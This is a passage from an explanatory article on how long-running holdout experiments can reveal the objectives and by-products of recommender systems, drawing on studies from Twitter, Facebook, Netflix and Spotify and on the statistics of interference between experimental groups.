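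Jutta Williams, a product lead at Twitter, said in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* that the tilt "wasn't intended to be a consequence of political affiliation". If we accept her account, a political tilt was not the specified objective, but it could still have been an unintended one.

When it announced the study, Twitter said that amplification is a problem if preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. This distinction differs from the one between an objective and a by-product, and it is hard to apply to a system that ranks by engagement, because the ranking depends both on which tweets people reply to and on how much weight the company gives replies. An unintended objective could also develop entirely through people's reactions, if the company kept choosing the versions of the algorithm that provoked the most profitable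 reactions.

Twitter amplified the right more than the left in all six countries with a significant difference. If either direction were equally likely in each country, this would happen only once in 64 times, so the pattern probably has a common cause. The agreement between countries does not by itself show an objective, because the cause could be either a style of tweeting that right-wing parties share or something in Twitter's ranking, which was used in all seven countries.

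Twitter could have tested these explanations further by comparing left-wing and right-wing tweets with the same predicted engagement. If ranking treated them alike, the tilt must have come from the predictions, and researchers could then have looked at what drove the predictions. Twitter could also have calculated the ratios for each year since 2016 to check whether the gap grew as it launched new versions. The published results for legislators cover only four and a half months, so they don't show whether the tilt was increasing.

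### Limits of the experiment

Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter had already used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the treatment changed over time, partly in response to the experiment itself. A Twitter employee told Slate that the algorithm changed "on an almost daily to weekly basis" (*Twitter's New Order*, 2017). Twitter did not train its models on the control group's data, but it regularly evaluated their predictions on that data and used the results to help decide which features to deploy. Results from the holdout therefore influenced the ranking and may have contributed to any unintended objective it acquired.

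The experiment also suffers from interference. Control users see tweets that people with the ranked timeline would not have written or shared without it. The researchers say the experiment therefore cannot give an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. They expect interference to shrink the difference between the groups, which would make the true effects of ranking larger than those reported.

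Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who also consulted for Twitter, was less sure about the direction of the error. In his US Senate testimony, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021), he pointed out that politicians and their staff had adapted their tweets to the ranked timeline. If everyone switched to chronological order, politicians and their staff would adapt again, for instance by tweeting more often, and the main results might disappear or even reverse. The study measures who gains from ranking while most users have it, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if Twitter abolished ranking.

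The experiment's length also makes the ratio harder to interpret. Eckles notes that users change whom they follow in response to what they see, and considers it an advantage that the study gave them time to do so. However, the ratio then combines two effects of ranking that the study cannot separate. Some treated users may have seen more of a politician because the models ranked the politician's tweets highly that day, and others because they had started following the politician years earlier, after finding the account through the ranked timeline.

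All six researchers had worked for Twitter as employees or paid consultants. They say they wrote down hypotheses in advance, though without publishing them, and that none of the company's internal reviewers asked for changes. Outsiders could request aggregated data and reproduce the main figures but could not check the raw records.

### What happened to the holdout

In 2021, Twitter said it still needed to investigate the causes of the tilt. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he disbanded the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, which had carried out the study, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

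According to Fortune (2023), Twitter began steering users towards a recommended feed called "For You" in January 2023 and partly backtracked two weeks later. A separate "Following" tab showed tweets in chronological order. If the control group received a working "For You" tab, it was no longer a never-exposed holdout. There seems to be no public record of whether this happened or whether the control group still exists.

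The code Twitter released in 2023 shows that the company was still measuring political effects in its experiments. Messing found that the code tracked how features affected prominent Democratic accounts, prominent Republican accounts and Musk's own, and sent the figures to the platform Twitter had used to decide which features to launch. The company soon deleted this part from the public code. Such figures could help catch a political tilt early. But if engineers had to keep the two parties' numbers equal before launching anything, partisan balance would have become part of the specified objective.

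None of this shows whether X kept the original control group. Outside researchers who compared the two feeds in the summer of 2023 recruited their own users and randomly assigned each to one feed. If X ended the holdout, it could build a new group never exposed to the algorithmic feed only from newly created accounts.

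## Interference between the holdout and everyone else

Twitter's control group still read tweets that existed only because other people had the ranked timeline, and any holdout on a social platform has this problem. So far, we have calculated effects as if each user had two potential outcomes. If other people's feeds also affect a user, that user has a separate potential outcome for every way of assigning the whole population to treatment or control. Each of the four imaginary users in the first example would have 2⁴ = 16.

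Statisticians avoid this by making the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, write a user's outcome as yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ), where zᵢ is the user's own assignment and z₋ᵢ is everyone else's. Without interference,

yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ) = yᵢ(zᵢ; z′₋ᵢ)

for any two ways, z₋ᵢ and z′₋ᵢ, of assigning the others. SUTVA also requires that there be no "hidden treatments", meaning that everyone assigned to a version really gets the same thing. A feed that keeps retraining on its users' data can break this rule, because its behavior then depends on who else has been using it.

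### How a feed affects people who don't have it

The most obvious channel for interference is the posts that holdout members read. In a 1% holdout, about 99% of the people a member follows have the feed. If the feed makes those people angrier, they write angrier posts, which the member then reads in chronological order.

Creators also adapt to whichever algorithm most of their audience uses. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) of the games platform Roblox mention that creators change their style, format and upload time. Users in the holdout receive the adapted posts too.

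Posts compete for limited attention, so a gain for one creator can be a loss for another. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a field experiment on a short-video platform that gives some idea of how far such shifts can spread. For a week, the platform showed a random 10% of users videos of celebrities encouraging people to go to sleep, between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75%. Over the following eight weeks, the group's feeds contained 6.8% more gaming videos and 2.5% fewer car videos than the control group's, although the campaign had nothing to do with either.

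The last channel is shared training data. Luo and colleagues think that late-night use rose because the recommender learned that there was unmet demand for celebrity content. If it trains on data from all users, some of what it learned will also change what the control group sees. Videos that become popular in the treated group may also rank higher for everyone.

### Direct and total effects

Under interference, "the effect of the feed" can mean either the direct effect or the total effect. The direct effect is the difference a user's own assignment makes while everyone else's stays the same. The total effect is the difference between everyone having the feed and nobody having it. *Detecting Treatment Interference under the K-Nearest-Neighbors Interference Model* (2022) defines both this way, along with an indirect effect, which is the change in a user's outcome when everyone else gets the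 treatment and the user's own assignment stays fixed.

A simple linear model shows how far apart they can be:

Y = a + tD + gp

Here D is 1 for users with the feed and 0 for the holdout, p is the share of the population that has the feed, and a is the average outcome when nobody has it. The direct effect is t and the indirect effect is g. A holdout measures

(a + t + gp) − (a + gp) = t

whereas the total effect is (a + t + g) − a = t + g. The term gp cancels from the first calculation because both groups live in the same world. A larger holdout would measure t more precisely, but it would still not measure g.

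The first row of the table below shows a possible history for the anger scores discussed earlier. The second row is about a tool that promotes creators' posts. The platform gives this tool to 99% of creators, and the outcome is a creator's daily views, in thousands.

| Outcome | Nobody has it | Holdout (1%) | Everyone else (99%) | Everybody has it | Holdout estimate | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
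| Anger: t = 2, g = 6 | 34 | 39.94 | 41.94 | 42 | 2 | 8 |
| Views: t = 2, g = −2 | 10 | 8.02 | 10.02 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The anger experiment detects a quarter of the total effect because it treats the holdout's score of about 40 as the level of anger without the feed, when the true level is 34. In the other experiment, the promotion tool gives creators almost no extra views, but the experiment shows a gain of 2,000 a day because the held-out creators have lost views to the rest. If g were −3, the tool would reduce everyone's views by 1,000, and the experiment would still show a gain of 2,000.

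The average outcome of the whole population contains the missing information. In the linear model it is a + (t + g)p, so each additional percentage point of users with the feed changes it by 0.01(t + g). *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) proves a more general result. When a separate coin flip decides each person's treatment, the average direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of a natural change in policy, whatever form the interference takes. A company could therefore compare the holdout's estimate with the change in the platform-wide average as it rolls out a feature. But elections, holidays and news also change that average, and a holdout is useful because such events affect both groups.

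### Do spillovers only shrink the estimate?

Researchers often argue that interference makes their estimates conservative. Huszár and colleagues expected this of the Twitter study, and Luo and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds. They reason that shared models and popular videos move the control group in the same direction as the treated group, which narrows the gap. They also argue that spillover in their experiment should be small, because only 10% of users were in the treated group and the campaign changed about 0.25% of the videos recommended to those users each day.

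This argument works when g has the same sign as t, as in the anger example. It fails when treated people gain at others' expense. Aronow and colleagues discuss a case from Kenya, where researchers randomly chose villages and then gave about $400 to half the households in each. Three years later, recipients consumed $235 a month on average and their neighbors $188. Using the neighbors as a holdout, we would conclude that the money raised consumption by $47. But households in villages that received no money consumed $217, so recipients consumed only $18 more than they did, and the neighbors consumed $29 less. Average consumption in the villages that received money was $211, slightly less than in villages that received none.

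The experiment covered villages where half the households received money, and giving it to everyone might have had a different result. It is still a clear example of a spillover making a within-village estimate far too large. Competition can cause similar errors online. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work on advertising with shared budgets in which the bias reached 230% of the effect.

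Adaptation by creators can bias a holdout in either direction. Zheng and Zhao define the bias at a treated share of ρ as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*

where τ_exp is the effect an experiment would find and τ* is the effect of a full launch. They argue that small launch tests tend to underestimate a new version, because creators have not yet adapted to it and its training data mostly comes from users of the old one. In one of their examples, tests of a redesigned thumbnail found no significant effect before launch in two separate groups of users, but analyses after launch found an improvement both times. Changes to ranking models also did better after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for these cases, and comparisons made after a launch may include other changes, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

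A holdout reverses the situation because the old version now operates in a world adapted to the new one. Suppose engagement depends on both the thumbnail format and the format creators have designed their images for.

| Format the user sees | Images designed for the old format | Images designed for the new format |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 9 |
| New | 10 | 12 |

In these invented figures, a launch test with a few users shows no effect, because both formats score 10 with the existing images. The total effect of switching is 12 − 10 = 2. A small holdout set aside at launch eventually shows a difference of 12 − 9 = 3, because its members see images that no longer suit their format. The holdout therefore exaggerates the new version's benefit, which the same adaptation had hidden before launch. The linear model cannot reproduce this, because in that model a change in p affects both groups equally.

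### When both groups train each other's models

In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025) use "symbiosis bias" for the errors that arise when two algorithms in an experiment learn from each other's data. They argue that an experiment should include the feedback between an algorithm and its own users, which would exist after a full launch, but block the feedback between the two algorithms, which exists only because of the experiment.

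In one simulation, 100 users chose from a catalog that grew by ten items in each of 100 periods. After ten periods of random recommendations, an experiment compared pairs of algorithms. One algorithm was given each user's preferences, one recommended at random, and two used past choices, one to find similar items and the other to find similar users. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. Often this happened because one algorithm benefited from the other's exploration. A recommender that never tries new items can look very good if it has data from another one that does.

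Brennan and colleagues also found signs of this bias in a large industrial recommender. In a 25% test that assigned whole countries, the treatment promoted recently published content. Among control countries, engagement with recent content rose more where users had previously engaged with content similar to that favored by users in treated countries. This relationship was close to zero among treated countries. The pattern is consistent with data about new content leaking into the control group's recommendations, but the researchers acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof. Countries with similar tastes may have changed together for other reasons.

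Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better in a comparison. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for multi-armed bandits, a standard model in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality. In the paper's example, a website recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. A "greedy" algorithm always recommends the company with the highest average rating. If the best company gets a bad first rating, the algorithm may never recommend it again. Its expected regret, the satisfaction that customers lose compared with always hiring the best company, therefore grows in proportion to the number of customers, T. The regret of a well-tuned algorithm that sometimes tries other companies grows only with log T.

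When the two run side by side and share ratings, the greedy algorithm's regret stops growing and remains below a constant. The exploring algorithm still loses reward to its experiments, so its regret continues to grow with log T and it appears worse. Li and colleagues confirmed the reversal in simulations with two options that succeeded 80% and 20% of the time. The comparison does not reverse if the worse algorithm's flaw is that it explores too much, since shared ratings don't stop it from exploring.

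A company that chose versions by such tests would tend to select ones that rely on other versions' exploration. Nobody specified that reliance, and it stops working once the chosen version serves everyone. Li and colleagues propose checking for this during a gradual launch. If average satisfaction across both groups falls as more users get the apparent winner, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm.

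How much this matters for a persistent holdout depends on what its members get. A chronological timeline has no ranking model to contaminate, and Twitter did not train its models on the control group's data. A holdout frozen on an old version is more vulnerable. If the old version is retrained on pooled data, about 99% of that data comes from people using the new version, and the old version may gradually learn the behaviors the holdout was meant to detect. Stopping the retraining causes a different bias, because the old version would have kept learning had it stayed in general use.

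### Separating the groups, and what it costs

If researchers know who influences whom, they can include that influence in the analysis. An exposure mapping sorts people by their own treatment and that of their contacts. Aronow and colleagues give an example with four categories, based on whether a person is treated and whether they have at least one treated contact. People with many contacts are more likely to have a treated one, so the analysis has to adjust for each person's probability of landing in each category, which researchers can calculate because they know how the lottery worked. The estimates can be wrong if the map of the network is inaccurate or if influence travels further than researchers assumed, for instance through friends of friends.

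An exposure mapping can't correct for interference in a 1% holdout, because almost everyone in the holdout has treated contacts. With independent assignment, a member with two contacts has a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are also in the holdout. With ten contacts, the chance is 1 in 10²⁰. The holdout therefore has almost no members whose outcomes would show what life is like without the feed, and no adjustment can make up for the missing data.

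Cluster randomization assigns groups of connected people to the same version of a product. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) developed the method for large social networks. A platform divides its users into clusters with many connections inside and few between them, then randomly assigns each cluster to one version. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a two-week test at Facebook of a new way to reply to Stories. Researchers formed clusters from past interactions and assigned some users by cluster and others individually. They mainly wanted to know how the change affected the people who posted Stories. Individual assignment is poorly suited to that question because it gives each creator a mix of viewers with and without the new feature.

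A related design at LinkedIn uses "ego-clusters", each built around one person and that person's contacts. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a later version increased the sample size fivefold while maintaining the quality of the clusters. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) used a pricing experiment on Airbnb to test the designs themselves.

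Clustering reduces precision because there are fewer units to randomize. The clusters with the least outside influence are often the largest. If a platform used countries, a 1% holdout would consist of about two, and we would learn little about a feed by comparing them with the rest of the world, since countries differ in so many other ways. Smaller clusters give more precise estimates but allow more influence between the holdout and everyone else.

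A platform can also measure g directly by varying the treated share between clusters, as the Kenyan experiment did between villages. Suppose that 90% of users have the feed in some towns and 10% in others. In the linear model, untreated users in the 90% towns differ from those in the 10% towns by 0.8g, or 4.8 points of anger if g is 6. This comparison captures only influence that stays within a town.

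Other designs block particular channels of interference. In a data-diverted experiment, each algorithm trains only on data from its own users. A user-corpus co-diverted experiment also splits the content, so that each group of users sees only the items assigned to that group. This prevents the two groups' posts from competing for the same viewers. Other companies use similar designs under names such as "two-sided randomization".

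Brennan and colleagues compare these designs with a model in which a user's outcome depends on the algorithm itself, the size of the catalog and the data the algorithm learns from:

Yᵢ = β_zᵢ + δ_zᵢ M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ_zᵢzⱼ

M is the number of items, wᵢⱼ measures how much user j's data affects user i's recommendations, and γ is the value of that data, which can depend on both users' algorithms. We can illustrate each design's error with invented figures. Suppose the new feed is inherently worth 2 points more than the old one. The full catalog adds 2 points to the new feed and 1 to the old. A complete set of training data adds 3 points to either algorithm if it comes from users of the new feed, and 1 point if it comes from users of the old. The total effect of switching is 2 + (2 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 5 points.

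| Design, with half the users in each group | Estimated effect | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 3.0 | Both algorithms learn from the same mixture of data |
| Clusters, with 30% of learning between clusters | 4.4 | Some data still mixes |
| Data-diverted | 4.0 | Each algorithm has half the data |
| User-corpus co-diverted | 3.5 | Each algorithm has half the data and half the catalog |

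Clustering does best here, but that depends on the figures used. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, all three designs usually reduced the bias, and in their main comparison co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least. The formula also omits some of the competition between items that co-diversion is meant to remove.

Dividing the data is especially awkward when one group is tiny. If a 1% holdout trains only on its own data, its algorithm gets about a hundredth as much data as the main one and may be worse for that reason alone. As a remedy, Brennan and colleagues describe creating a second group of the same size, which uses the current version and also trains only on its own data. The platform then compares only these two groups. This doubles the number of users with an inferior service, and the platform has to train and store additional models.

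Weighted training is meant to avoid discarding data. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, starts with two copies of the current model, one for each group. A separate classifier estimates the probability, G, that each recommendation came from the treated group. If a share p of users is treated, the treated model weights that example by G/p in training, and the control model weights it by (1 − G)/(1 − p). For example, if half the users are in each group and the treated algorithm shows a certain kind of video three times as often as the control algorithm does, G is 0.75 for those videos and the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Each model then learns from everyone's data, reweighted to resemble what its own algorithm would have produced.

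Si tested this in 100 simulated experiments, each with 1.28 million users, on a platform that chose between short and long videos. Ordinary pooled training had a bias of −0.059 in viewing time, compared with −0.005 for weighted training. Separate training also had a small bias, 0.008, but its estimates varied more than three times as much. When both groups had the same algorithm, tests with a nominal 5% error rate under weighted training falsely reported a difference in viewing time 9% of the time and in the share of short videos 45% of the time. Separate training was worse, with false alarms in 60–94% of cases depending on the metric. Anyone using either method to look for an unexpected effect would need a better way to calculate the uncertainty.

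A 1% holdout would also produce extreme weights. In the holdout's model, an item that both versions show equally often has a weight of 1, but an item that only the old version shows has a weight of 100, so a few unusual clicks could have a large influence. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for online advertising, which is to discard data from the other group when the two models disagree too much about which ad to choose or how much to bid. In a live test, this kept business metrics closer to those of an interference-free model than either full sharing or complete separation did, although the best thresholds for disagreement depended on the setting.

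Shen and colleagues measured how much separating content reduced viewing on Snap's short-video platform. They gave every group the same algorithm, so any difference had to come from the experimental design. With 10% of viewers in each group, reducing the available creators from 70% to 10% lowered viewing time for new and little-known content by 12.3% and completed views by 19.0%. A group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators lost 29.8% of viewing time. The effects on the feed as a whole were about a tenth as large, partly because people watched more established content instead.

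One explanation is that a smaller catalog contains fewer excellent matches for each viewer. If match quality has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that exceptionally good matches are rare but not vanishingly so, the proportion of engagement lost with a fraction p of the catalog is approximately

L(p) = 1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. This loss does not shrink as the platform grows. Shen and colleagues estimated α at 14.9 for viewing time and 9.2 for completed views. For an isolated 1% holdout, the formula gives losses of 27% and 39%, and the real losses could be larger, since it underestimated those in the 2% group. To keep the loss of viewing time below 5%, each group would need 47% of the platform. For completed views it would need 62%, which is impossible with two groups.

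Most of this loss cancels if both groups are equally small, but not if the platform compares an isolated 1% holdout with all other users, who have the full catalog. The holdout would look less engaged even if the two feeds were identical, and an analyst could mistake the difference for a sign that the new feed is habit-forming.

Switching everyone back and forth between versions avoids splitting the catalog or having two groups at the same time. But Li and colleagues point out that the effects of one version carry over into the period of the next. This design therefore doesn't work for anger that takes months to build up or fade.

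### What a 1% holdout can detect

An ordinary 1% holdout is good at detecting how a feed affects people through their own screens, such as whether the order of posts makes them sleep less, follow different accounts or get angrier. It cannot detect changes that affect everybody at once, such as those in the tone of public debate, in what politicians choose to write about or in marketplace prices. The same would apply to an economy full of AI agents. For effects that involve competition or adaptation, the estimate can be misleading.

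| Unintended effect | What a 1% holdout shows |
|---|---|
| People stay up later because of what their own feed shows them | Most of the effect, unless the groups share training data |
| Posts become angrier everywhere | Little or nothing, because the holdout reads them too |
| Promoted creators take viewers from others | A gain for promoted creators, even if total viewing is unchanged |
| Creators abandon formats that suited the old feed | An exaggerated benefit of the new feed |

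This blind spot is a serious problem for measuring harm, but less so for finding unintended objectives. The ordinary A/B tests a company uses to choose versions have the same blind spot, because they also compare users who share the same public conversation. Suppose one version makes all posts angrier, and angry posts get more clicks from everyone. Clicks rise in the control group too, so the version gains no advantage in the test. The company may still launch it for other reasons, but its tests don't select for the change in public debate, so that change is more likely to be a by-product than an objective. The tests can select for versions that make their own users angrier, and a holdout can detect that effect.

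There are exceptions. A version can win an ordinary test by taking attention or sales from the control group, so these tests can select for effects that benefit nobody overall. A company may also judge versions by platform-wide totals, which include the effects of changes to the public conversation. Cluster randomization can also select for such effects, because a version's results include how its users affect one another. If a company started assigning launch tests by country, it would estimate total effects better, but it could also begin to select for versions that make national debates angrier. A holdout of individual users scattered across those countries would show little of this effect.

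## What companies' own long-running holdouts have found

Twitter published an unusually full account of its holdout. Information about other companies' holdouts comes from workshop papers by their staff, a few academic studies and documents leaked from Facebook. Most of these holdouts measured business outcomes such as time spent, so they are better evidence of how effects change over time than of what a system is optimizing for, though a few provide evidence of both.

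### Holdouts as targets

Companies also use holdouts to set goals. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the experience of staff from seven platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They distinguish four levels at which a platform can maximize something. At the lowest level, a ranking formula adds up predictions, such as the probability of a click. At the second, the company uses launch tests of one to two weeks to help decide which changes to release. At the third, a team may have to improve some metric over 6 to 12 months relative to a holdout that did not get the team's changes. At the top, the company has goals such as daily users or revenue.

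When a company uses a holdout to set a team's goal, the holdout becomes part of the optimizer. A team that has to raise daily use relative to the holdout by the end of the year will favor changes whose benefits take months to appear, including changes that work by altering people's habits. This can happen even if the ranking formula doesn't include habits. An auditor therefore needs to know the goals at all four levels, because an effect that isn't in the formula may still be a target at a higher level.

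### Effects that changed sign

Facebook assigned a random group of users to a "minimal integrity holdout", in which the ranking formula had fewer terms for the quality of posts. The most important of these terms penalized clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from a leaked document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz, and they don't say how large the decline was.

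Sigerson and colleagues list this among several experiments whose early and late results pointed in opposite directions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms from ranking | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
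| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

If Facebook had judged the quality terms only by activity in a one-month test, it would have dropped them. Clickbait would then have spread because it raised the score, which would make it an unintended objective. The later fall in activity would be a by-product, since lower activity does not help any version of the feed win a test. Facebook could not have determined from the holdout alone which effect was the objective and which was the by-product. It would also have needed to know what the launch tests measured and for how long.

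The two-year result may partly reflect changes Facebook made to its main feed during that time, which is a general problem with long holdouts. YouTube's result is easier to interpret because it concerns one change over three months. If YouTube had stopped the test at three weeks, it would have seen only a loss.

In other long tests, the effect changed in size but not in direction. At Pinterest, adding badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more diverse, the number of people watching at least one video a day rose, and the increase kept growing during a test of more than four months.

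### Advertising

Users learn how much attention ads deserve. People who keep seeing unhelpful ads start to ignore them, which Google calls "ad blindness", while better ads lead people to pay more attention, which it calls "ad sightedness". Sigerson and colleagues report that when Google experimented with the number of ads, these learned effects grew quickly at first and then leveled off, roughly along an exponential curve. On mobile phones, they were still growing after many weeks.

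Pandora, an internet radio service, ran an advertising experiment for 21 months. Effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. If the effects followed an exponential curve, they took at least about two months to reach half their final size, and a two-week test would have shown only about 15% of the final effect. The Pandora researchers also tried to estimate the long-term effects from ordinary data, without the random assignment. These estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

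Facebook ran a much longer experiment, withholding ads from a random 0.5% of users for nine years, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. To find out whether ads made Facebook less valuable to people, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) recruited about 53,000 users with and without ads and measured how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could have real consequences. The median was $31.95, with no significant difference between the groups. The study could have detected a difference of $3.18, so it rules out a loss of more than about 10% of the median value.

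Either the ads bother people little, or their benefits, such as helping people find products, make up for the annoyance. The people who disliked ads most may also have left Facebook before anyone surveyed them. In the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in 2025, four of the seven authors list Meta, Facebook's parent company, as their employer. The study still shows why persistent holdouts are useful, because researchers could use the group to answer a new question years after Facebook created it. But the price people put on Facebook is only one outcome, and ads could have changed what people buy or believe without changing that price.

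### Facebook's ranking holdouts

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favor "meaningful social interactions", which it measured by reactions such as comments. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list a leaked document titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout" in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Cunningham and colleagues describe two results from 2018 that may come from the same research. In one holdout test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group.

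The second result is fairly strong evidence against a large direct effect. If half of the respondents were in each group, the standard error would be

√(1/50,000 + 1/50,000) ≈ 0.006 standard deviations

and the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. A smaller holdout would have made it less precise. The total effect could still have been larger, for the reasons in the previous section. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point when they note that many publishers say they respond to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users do not capture.

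Several platforms have also kept some users on a mostly chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and the differences lasted for months or years. Their feeds usually included quality filters and rules about variety, so they were not purely chronological.

*Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reports a withdrawal experiment from February 2018, in which a Facebook researcher all but switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. According to the findings quoted by Techdirt, these users engaged less and hid 50% more posts, but they scrolled for longer in search of something interesting and so saw more ads. Facebook made more money without ranking. If it had been tuning the ranking to maximize short-run ad revenue, switching it off should have reduced that revenue, so the rise is evidence against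 that objective. Long-run revenue could still be the objective, since ranking could sacrifice some income now to keep people coming back.

Ranking may also make people less willing to post personal news, an effect that would be hard to see in any of these tests. In another leaked presentation, a Facebook employee argued that because a good ranking hides posts from people with whom a user has little in common, accepting a friend request has almost no downside, and people then become less willing to share anything personal with all the friends they have added. Colleagues disagreed, and this is an argument rather than a measurement. If the argument is right, users in a chronological holdout would still have friends who had stopped posting personal news.

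### Netflix and the moderately popular title

Netflix published the most informative of these studies for separating effects from objectives. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a frozen holdout that ran for 60 days between February and April 2025. The experiment included 8,559,252 subscribers and measured the combined effect of every improvement Netflix made to the recommender during those 60 days.

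The researchers grouped titles by how often people played them, calling the top 5% "superstars", the bottom half the "long tail" and the rest the "middle tail". The updated system recommended superstars less and middle-tail titles more, with little change for the long tail. Viewing shifted in the same direction.

To measure concentration, Aridor and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all titles' shares:

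HHI = Σ sⱼ²

If three titles have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Moving two percentage points from the first title to the second lowers it to about 0.373. At Netflix, the index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays.

Subscribers also used the service slightly more. View hours rose by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%. These changes came from only two months of routine work. Other Netflix research estimates that going back to the main algorithm of ten years ago would cut the number of days on which people play something by 4%. The holdout experiment found an increase of 0.21% in that measure, about a twentieth as much.

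Aridor and colleagues report that Netflix did not design any of the changes to target titles by popularity, and that none specifically optimized plays of middle-tail titles. The releases altered the models' structure, training and input data, the weight given to actions such as plays and ratings, and the rankers for particular parts of the interface. The system optimizes engagement signals that Netflix uses to predict whether members will stay. An auditor who saw only the shift in recommendations might instead suspect that Netflix was steering subscribers away from hits, perhaps to depend on them less.

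Their explanation is that a recommender has little data about less popular titles, so when it is unsure what someone would like best, it tends to recommend a hit. In a simplified version of their model, each user has one favorite title, which is a superstar, a middle-tail title or a long-tail title. Let p_M be the share of users whose favorite is in the middle tail, and q_M the probability that the recommender correctly identifies it. With L for the long tail, the shares of recommendations are

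Middle tail: p_M q_M
Long tail: p_L q_L
Superstars: 1 − p_M q_M − p_L q_L

In the invented example below, half of users prefer a superstar, 40% a middle-tail title and 10% a long-tail title. An update helps the recommender identify more of the favorites that aren't superstars.

| | Middle-tail favorites identified | Long-tail favorites identified | Middle-tail share | Long-tail share | Superstar share |
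|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 20% | 24% | 2.0% | 74.0% |
| After the update | 65% | 22% | 26% | 2.2% | 71.8% |

As the recommender in this model becomes more accurate, it recommends superstars less often, because its mistakes all favored them. Nothing in the model rewards it for choosing moderately popular titles. If its mistakes had favored obscure titles, the same gain in accuracy would have made recommendations more concentrated, which is a good reason to call the shift a by-product.

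The evidence for this explanation is decent but not conclusive. The model predicts the middle tail gains most, but only because Aridor and colleagues assume better technology helps most there. They justify the assumption with a more detailed model, in which it holds only for systems that are already fairly accurate. The rise in engagement fits their account, since subscribers would have played less if Netflix had just replaced hits with titles they didn't want. But the rise would also fit a system that had come to favor middle-tail titles because they keep people watching. Netflix could distinguish these explanations by checking whether a superstar and a middle-tail title with the same predicted engagement get the same rank.

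It is also unclear whether people liked the titles they watched any better. They finished or watched a substantial part of about 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But a slightly smaller share of their ratings were positive, and a slightly smaller share of their plays lasted at least 30 minutes or to the end. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles that they cared less about. The researchers tried to correct for this but could not establish whether the typical match between viewer and title improved.

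Much of the case for an innocent explanation depends on Netflix's account of what it changed, and all six authors worked there. The holdout data would look the same if one of the releases had contained a hidden penalty for popular titles, so an outside auditor would need the release records as well as the results.

### Recommendations that stayed fixed and recommendations that learned

A Spotify experiment also found an effect on variety, though the only aim was to get people to listen to more podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, half of the experiment's groups saw ten podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music listening. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

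Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.90%. Among people who played any podcasts, it reduced the variety of categories per person by 11.51%, while listeners became 5.96% more different from one another. Personalization also attracted new listeners, who may have had narrower tastes and so lowered the average variety, but the researchers estimated that variety also fell among people who would have listened anyway.

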